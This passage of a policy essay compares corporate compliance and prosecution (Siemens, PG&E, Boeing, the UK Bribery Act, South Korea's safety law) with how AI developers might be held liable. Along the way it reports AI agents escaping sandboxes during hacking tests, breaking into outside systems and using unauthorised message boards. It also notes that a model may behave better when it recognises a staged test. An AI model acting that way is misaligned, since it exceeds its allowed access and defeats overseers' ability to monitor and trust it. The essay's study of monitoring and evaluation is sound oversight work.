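Siemens paid by far the largest penalty, which is consistent with the theory that fines must be large to matter, but it also changed its leaders, faced pressure from several countries at once and had an easier problem. A company can prevent many bribes by controlling who may send money. PG&E had to clear trees along tens of thousands of miles of lines every year, and Boeing had to get thousands of workers to do each step properly while under pressure to deliver. An AI developer's problem is more like theirs, because every new model can find a new way out of a sandbox. However, the developer runs its tests on computers it controls, so it can check all of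 them automatically, which PG&E could not do with trees.

### Punishing a company that the government needs

All three companies were hard to punish because other people depended on them. Siemens sold trains, power stations and medical scanners to governments. American prosecutors considered the risk that a conviction would exclude it from public contracts, which was one reason they charged it with false accounting rather than bribery. PG&E supplies energy to about 16 million people. After its bankruptcy, a trust for fire victims owned more than a fifth of its shares, so a heavy fine would have taken money from the people PG&E had harmed.

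Bruno notes in *Boeing To Avoid Criminality In U.S. Deal For 737 MAX Crashes* that Boeing is both the leading American aircraft maker and a large defence contractor. Two months before the non-prosecution agreement, the government had chosen it to build the next American fighter jet. A felony conviction would have forced the government either to make exceptions for Boeing or to find another supplier, and for some aircraft there is none. This does not prove that defence needs influenced the deal, and the prosecutors gave other reasons for it.

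Frontier AI developers are moving into a similar position. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If government agencies came to rely on one developer's models for intelligence or cyber defence, prosecutors would hesitate to seek an order withdrawing those models, and a judge might back down as Alsup did over the power cuts.

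Customers' dependence on a company is much less of an obstacle to remedies that keep its service running. Judge Alsup could make PG&E hire inspectors without cutting off any customers. A court could similarly order a developer to monitor every hacking test live, keep the logs for five years and give an outside expert the power to stop a test. This would barely affect government customers, though it might delay a release. Boeing's case suggests that a deal with prosecutors should name such measures, because Boeing's general promise to run an effective anti-fraud programme had little effect on its factories.

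Someone also has to check whether the measures work. The FAA could measure Boeing's production and hold back aircraft, but no American agency can hold back a frontier model until its developer's tests are safe. A monitor could fill part of this gap if the monitor's team included not only lawyers but also people who can read agents' logs.

The greatest weakness is that prosecutors can change their minds. They decided within a year that Boeing no longer needed the monitor they had called necessary, and Judge O'Connor, who thought this endangered the public, could not stop them. He found no bad faith, so a new administration with different priorities is enough to cause such a reversal, even without corruption. An AI developer on good terms with the White House could reasonably expect its deal to become milder over time. If the developer had fallen out with the White House, prosecutors with "sole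 discretion" over what counts as a breach could revive a serious charge over a minor lapse. In either case, the company would have a reason to spend money on political influence instead of safer tests.

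## Evidence on whether compliance programmes work or exist only on paper

Boeing hired a compliance chief and trained its staff while workers at one of its factories certified steps that nobody had done. Some legal scholars expect this gap between programme and practice wherever the law rewards companies for having a compliance programme, and research partly supports them. Studies have found little sign that programmes reduce violations, and the effects they have found from punishment are weak and inconsistent. The evidence for surprise inspections and publicity is better, but it comes from ordinary workplaces, not AI developers.

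### Why a company might produce documents instead of safety

Paper compliance means policies and records that satisfy a legal test without changing what the company does. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), explains how the law can encourage it. American law treats a company more leniently if its compliance programme is "effective". But judges and regulators can rarely observe effectiveness, particularly after an offence, so they look for its usual signs, such as a code of conduct, training sessions and a complaints procedure. A company can put these in place and continue profitable misconduct.

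Krawiec expects careless companies to escape part of their punishment, and careful ones to waste money on unnecessary procedures because a missing policy looks bad in court. Lawyers and consultants add to the problem because they advise companies on what "effective" means, which legislators leave vague, and also earn money from the programmes.

Many of her examples come from employment law, where judges have assessed such programmes more often than criminal courts have. In a case from 2000, an employee of the supermarket chain Publix had complained informally to three managers about harassment. The appeals court held that the company did not know about the harassment, because its policy named other channels for complaints. If a court treated an AI developer the same way, an engineer's chat message reporting that AI agents were using an unauthorised message board might not count as a warning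 to the company.

A compliance programme can exist only on paper even when a company adopts it in good faith. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that managers come to equate compliance with having grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies, and that judges then adopt the same view. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) found that federal judges increasingly deferred to such structures, especially when they had to rule on something they could not observe directly. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) analysed a representative sample of judicial opinions from the first 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It found that employers were much more likely to win when the judge inferred fair treatment from the existence of a policy without examining how it worked.

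These were civil cases, and a prosecutor can subpoena far more than an employee's lawyer usually gets. But outsiders find a hacking test harder to judge than a complaints procedure, so they may be more tempted to rely on documents.

*Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance* (Laufer, 1999) compares compliance to insurance. A company spends just enough on compliance to shift blame onto "wayward" employees, and then has less reason to be careful, like a driver who takes more risks once insured. An AI developer could blame the incident responder who let a test continue, the contractor who set up the machines, or the AI agent, which no court can punish.

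Companies spend heavily on compliance. By 2017, JPMorgan employed more people in compliance, risk and related control jobs than New York City had uniformed police officers, according to Laufer (2017, *A Very Special Regulatory Milestone*).

### Can a weak programme still help?

A company that hires a safety officer for show may end up with someone who takes the job seriously. That person can ask for money, object in meetings and use the law to back up their arguments, and they have more influence in the company if the regulator is their ally. *Governing Inside the Organization* (Gray and Silbey, 2014), an ethnographic study of safety practices, found that people in an organisation see the regulator as an ally, a threat or an obstacle, depending on their expertise, their authority and how regularly they deal with it.

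Even a poor compliance programme creates records that prosecutors can use. Boeing ignored much of what its staff reported about false certifications, but prosecutors relied on those reports when they declared that the company had broken its agreement with them.

Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) studied 708 American workplaces over three decades to see which diversity measures led to more women and Black people in management. Diversity training and evaluations of managers had the least effect. Making particular people or committees responsible for results had the most, and training also worked better in workplaces that did this. This is the best evidence that a programme that looks symbolic can have real effects, but it also shows that this happens mainly when the programme makes somebody responsible for results instead of only providing training. For AI developers, this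 is an argument for spending less on training and more on people responsible for keeping sandboxes secure.

### Do companies with programmes break the law less often?

*Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality* (McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers, 2002) compared companies' compliance programmes with their later violations of federal workplace safety rules, measuring nearly every element that the Sentencing Guidelines recommend. The programmes made no difference to violations overall. Companies with more of the recommended elements had more wilful and repeated violations, the kinds that managers are most likely to know about. McKendall and colleagues suspected that some companies used their programmes to hide managers' involvement or to reduce their liability. Of the other factors they examined, only falling profits were clearly associated with violations, which were more common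 when profits fell.

The link between programmes and wilful violations may arise because companies build up their programmes when they are already in trouble. The study is therefore weak evidence that programmes do harm, but better evidence that they do little good, because a strong protective effect should have shown up somewhere in the results.

Krawiec identified only two other large studies of whether compliance programmes deter violations, and neither found that they did. One covered actions by four federal agencies against 485 corporations between 1973 and 1980, and found little relationship between codes of conduct and violations. She also describes interviews with 57 employees of four large Canadian companies, who overwhelmingly said that their employer's code had not changed their behaviour, and some of whom had never consulted it.

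All this research is old, and most of it tests whether a company has a programme, not how good the programme is. Averaging good and bad programmes together can hide the effect of the good ones. But a court that gives credit for a programme's visible elements also fails to assess its quality, so the studies are still fair grounds for criticising that practice.

### Does punishing companies deter them?

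The most thorough review of research on punishment is *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), written for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that collects evidence on social policies. It identified 265 eligible studies and calculated 25 average effects for different kinds of legal intervention. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them.

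The average correlation between punishing companies and lawful behaviour was 0.083 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) across ten results that compared companies at one point in time. It was slightly negative across the two results that followed companies over time. Neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. A mixture of interventions had a statistically significant average correlation of 0.114 at company level, but that accounts for only about 1% of the differences between companies. Older studies and those with weaker methods tended to find more deterrence, so these averages may overstate the effect.

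*Corporate Crime Deterrence* does not prove that prosecution fails. Its definition of corporate crime includes civil and administrative violations, so the review does not test criminal liability alone. Many studies also use official records, which can hide a fall in violations because stricter enforcement uncovers more of them. Researchers could study only the penalties that companies faced, which were mostly small and unlikely, so they could not test whether a large and probable fine would work.

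*What Works?* (Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up, used 80 results from 58 studies and reached a similar conclusion. Only a mixture of interventions had a consistent deterrent effect. Among single interventions, only regulatory policy, which includes inspections, had a significant effect on companies, and not in every kind of study. In a reply, *In Search of Donald Campbell*, Braithwaite (2016) argues that inspections are particularly important and work best when the regulator has a range of penalties available. On this view, prosecution is useful mainly as a threat that supports the regulator's inspections.

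### The UK Bribery Act changed where companies did business

Britain's offence of failing to prevent bribery is a close model for the offence that Slabe proposes for AI developers. Global Anticorruption Blog's *The UK’s Failure-to-Prevent-Bribery Offense Has Succeeded in Preventing Bribery* (2025) cites settlements worth more than £1 billion and an early study in which large British companies strengthened their programmes. But settlements for past bribery don't show that companies now pay fewer bribes, and the theory that compliance exists only on paper also predicts that companies will strengthen their programmes. *Analysing the impact of the failure to prevent bribery offence* (2024), which examines companies' annual reports, notes that little research exists on how the offence affected their behaviour.

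Economic studies of the UK Bribery Act offer better evidence that companies changed their behaviour. In *Bribes and Firm Value*, Zeume (2016) reports that British companies operating in very corrupt countries lost market value around the Act's passage, while their foreign competitors there gained. The British companies' sales in such regions then grew 12 percentage points more slowly than their competitors', and they opened fewer subsidiaries there. In *The Impact of Anticorruption Laws*, Sanseverino found that American companies subject to the Act also cut back in corrupt countries, although American law already banned them from bribing foreign officials. The cuts were larger at companies that faced a greater risk of enforcement.

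Auditors also noticed the risk. *Bribes and Audit Fees*, by Hadjigavriel, Gutierrez and Rodriguez, shows that companies subject to the Act paid higher audit fees if they worked in more corrupt countries, and that the cost of extra compliance work does not explain the increase.

This is the strongest evidence here that a criminal law can change what companies do and not only what they write. Much of the change came before prosecutors had won any large case. It is not evidence that the compliance programmes worked, because companies seem to have responded at least partly by avoiding risky markets rather than learning to operate honestly in them, and some of their foreign competitors may have paid the bribes instead.

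An AI developer could respond similarly to a new offence by running fewer hacking tests. If the tests were reckless, that would be an improvement. But a developer that stopped measuring how well its models can hack would know less about them when it released them, and a less careful competitor might take its customers.

### South Korea made safety failures a crime

South Korea has come closer than most countries to the kind of law that reformers want for AI developers. Under its *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021), a company and its responsible executives can be found guilty if someone dies because they did not set up and run a proper safety system. An executive faces at least a year in prison or a fine, and the company faces a fine of up to 5 billion won (about US$3.5 million). The Act took effect in January 2022 for companies with at least 50 employees and for large construction projects,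 and two years later for smaller businesses.

Because the Act took effect later for small companies, Park, Woo and Lee could compare companies it covered with those it did not yet cover. Their study in the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine* used national statistics from 2017 to 2023 and found no significant difference between the two groups in how injuries and deaths changed. Rates of occupational disease did fall in construction, but this is hard to interpret because many such diseases take years to develop and one good result among several industries could be luck.

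Two years may be too short to test the Act fairly. Small companies knew that it would soon apply to them and may have prepared early, which would hide part of its effect. Deaths are also rare enough that a modest improvement is hard to detect.

Enforcement has been slow. In August 2025, South Korea's parliamentary research service, NARS, concluded that the Act's goals "remain unfulfilled". NARS surveyed all 1,252 cases under the Act, of which 917 were still unresolved, according to Asia Business Daily. Courts had acquitted 10.7% of defendants, compared with 3.1% in criminal cases generally. The deterrence formula predicts little change when convictions are this slow and uncertain.

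The evidence also fits the theory that compliance programmes exist only on paper. About a month after the Act took effect, Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* described companies working to avoid responsibility for accidents instead of preventing them. Later verdicts may have encouraged this. According to Bizhankook, guilty verdicts most often cited a missing procedure for finding and fixing hazards (24 cases) or missing standards for evaluating safety managers (22). Only six cited a failure to provide the necessary budget. A procedure for finding hazards can save lives, but a company can also write one quickly without changing how it works.

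Workplace deaths have since fallen. Kim (2026), in *While total workplace deaths hit record low, manufacturing sector fatalities soar 79%*, reports 113 in the first quarter of 2026, 24 fewer than a year earlier, despite the rise in manufacturing. Financial News (2026) reports that construction deaths have been falling since the Act and since the government intensified its site inspections. Nobody can yet separate the effect of the Act from that of the inspections, and Bizhankook adds a third cause, a slump in construction that left fewer people on building sites.

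*Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?* (Park and Hahn, 2024) uses an economic model to suggest that harsher liability for managers does not guarantee fewer accidents, because much depends on how far managers can control what workers do. AI developers have more control over their AI agents than managers have over workers in some ways, since they can stop every agent at once, but less in others, since they cannot reliably predict what an agent will try.

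### Inspections and publicity have clearer effects

One of the best studies in this field examines safety inspections rather than prosecution. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California's safety regulator had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that it could have chosen but did not. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs. Because the selection was random, the inspections almost certainly caused the difference. Few studies of corporate crime provide such strong evidence of causation.

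Johnson (2020) studied the effect of publicising workplace safety violations. From 2009, the federal workplace safety agency issued press releases about companies with fines above a threshold, usually $40,000. Johnson compared what happened after fines just above and just below it. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations at their next inspections. He calculated that the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to have the same effect as one press release.

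Inspections do not always have lasting effects. Fan and colleagues examined 4,474 safety violations at 2,965 listed American manufacturers and found that enforcement had only a limited effect on later violations. Companies with past violations were less likely to repeat them, so they may have fixed only the specific problems that inspectors found. OpenAI's repairs in early July 2026 also fixed only the specific problems that had been found.

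Inspections may also make companies' promises more credible. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied American factories that had committed to police their own air pollution. Factories were more likely to keep this promise if regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, and if they had made the promise without being explicitly threatened with punishment. Those with the worst records were least likely to keep it. This suggests that an AI developer's safety framework is worth more if outsiders regularly check it, and that a company that adopts one only to please prosecutors may not follow it.

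Publicity seems to have worked at least once in the AI industry, when Anthropic searched its own test records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, although no law required the search. But frontier AI developers are few and already attract constant press coverage, so one more press release would probably affect them less than it would a little-known factory.

### Do AI developers follow their own frameworks?

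Outsiders can only partly tell whether developers' compliance programmes work, because most independent assessments score what developers publish. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) checked 16 companies against the voluntary commitments the companies had made to the White House. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven of the companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft because they had published nothing that earned a point, though they may still have had protections in place.

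The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, has graded developers on a wider range of practices. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top grade, a C+. Seven months later, both disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The grades may still have been right, because companies that test and publish more also have more incidents to report. But nobody could have learned from the public documents that Anthropic's supposedly offline test machines had internet access, or that OpenAI did not monitor its hacking tests.

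California's SB 53 was supposed to make developers' safety frameworks binding. In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose hacking ability the company had rated as high. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring special safeguards against misbehaviour by such a model. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. California does not appear to have penalised OpenAI over this complaint or the one the Midas Project made months later about missing risk assessments.

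The February dispute illustrates Krawiec's point about vague law. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and decided that it had complied. Its reading may be correct, but a framework is a weak constraint if the company that wrote it can clarify it after a release. If a promise had two reasonable meanings, a prosecutor could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company broke it.

Some lapses are easy for a company to find. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had completed one round of tests three days later than its framework allowed, a lapse that could be found by checking the dates. The more dangerous failures took much longer to find, such as when OpenAI's models accessed Australian public websites and the incident that Anthropic's first search missed. Outside testers also found gaps in one developer's monitoring of its agents, and the developer then extended the monitoring.

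None of this shows that the frameworks exist only on paper. Both companies had built monitoring software, and both searched enormous archives when they learned of a problem. In several cases the precaution described in the framework existed, but nobody had checked whether it covered the most dangerous work.

### How to tell a real programme from a paper one

The most direct way to find out whether a compliance programme works is to test it without warning. Eugene Soltes (2020) did this by contacting the hotlines for reporting misconduct at nearly 250 companies. About a fifth of the companies had some obstacle that would have hindered a real report, and reading their policies would not have revealed it.

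A regulator or outside expert could test an AI developer's monitoring by staging escapes from a sandbox. If the developer's staff and software caught 15 out of 20 staged escapes, they would probably miss about a quarter of similar real ones. If the developer had recorded 15 real escapes in a year, about 20 had probably occurred. This estimate would be too low if the staged escapes were easier to catch than those of a clever agent, but it would still give a jury much better evidence of whether the monitoring works than a written policy would.

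Incident counts are a weak measure of whether a compliance programme works, because a company can lower them by not looking for incidents. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) found that companies whose employees made more use of internal reporting systems later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. An AI developer with no reports of agents misbehaving may therefore have a worse programme than one with hundreds. But Boeing received plenty of reports and still had serious safety failures, so a better sign is how many reports led to a change.

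| Precaution | Easy to produce | Harder to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Test machines are offline | A written rule, or a contractor's assurance | Results of surprise attempts to open an outside web page from these machines |
| Software monitors every agent | A policy that names the software | The share of staged escapes it caught, and how long the alerts took |
| Staff can stop a test | An organisation chart | Dated records of stopped tests, including expensive ones |
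| Staff report problems | Training certificates | The number of reports, and the changes that followed |
| Outsiders review the work | A list of evaluators | The evaluators' own account of what they saw and what the company withheld |

Companies can game these measures too, once they know what a test looks like. Volkswagen installed software that detected emissions tests and reduced a car's emissions only during them. An AI developer might game a test without meaning to, because a model may behave better than usual when it recognises that an escape is staged. Testers should therefore vary their methods and keep them secret.

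Whether staff have the authority to stop work needs to be checked separately, since both PG&E and OpenAI carried on after a warning. An evaluator could send the person on call a realistic warning at three in the morning and see whether they stop the test that is running. If they have to wake a manager, who then has to ask the head of research, nobody on duty has the power to act in time.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

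In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outsiders observe their practices, not just read their documents. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, would get access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

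OpenAI followed in mid-November by reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Letting evaluators read internal messages and watch tests as they run is a serious answer to the problem of compliance programmes that exist only on paper, because the evaluators do not need to infer safety from a policy document. An evaluator with that access might well have noticed that OpenAI's monitor was off during the hacking tests. METR is also freer to publish its findings than bank examiners, whose reports are normally secret under American law.

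Limits on what evaluators can examine matter more than limits on what they can publish. Redacting a technical detail does little harm if the evaluators can say that OpenAI or Anthropic removed something and whether it affects their conclusions. Wijk and colleagues did this in their report on the Hugging Face incident, but the earlier warnings were outside their remit. Delaying publication could also do harm if the developer released a model in the meantime.

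Examiners who work inside a company can still miss serious problems in units they don't cover. The New York Times reported in 2012 that about 110 government examiners worked inside JPMorgan, but none worked in the offices of the investment unit whose trades lost the bank more than $6 billion. Six people at Anthropic cannot watch everything either, so it matters whether they or the company decides what they examine.

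Evaluators also depend on the companies they evaluate. Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer needs the developer's permission for access, and may soften criticism to avoid losing it. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much this can matter. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. For a random group of factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their measurements. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

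METR and the other evaluators have reputations to protect and publish much of their work, so they are unlikely to behave like the auditors in Gujarat. But the developers chose them, and METR works inside both companies. A government could adopt much of the Gujarat design by keeping a list of qualified evaluators, assigning them to developers and paying them from a levy on the industry. Random assignment might be impractical because so few people are qualified, but central payment and occasional checks by a second team would be practical.

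Criminal liability could strengthen these arrangements with outside evaluators or reduce them to the kind of symbol that Edelman described. A developer that had to prove it took reasonable precautions would want a credible outsider to testify that its monitoring worked, but it might also try to cite the evaluators' mere presence as a defence. A court should therefore ask what the evaluators examined and whether the company acted on their findings.

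If the law simply punished every break-in, evaluators would add to a company's legal risk, for the same reason that Arlen gives for companies' reluctance to monitor themselves. A prosecutor could subpoena the evaluators' notes, and the company could not withhold them as advice from its lawyers. A developer's lawyers might then recommend letting evaluators examine less, or not using them at all, and no American law would stop the company from taking that advice. Legislators could remove that choice by giving evaluators a legal right of access, as bank examiners already have.
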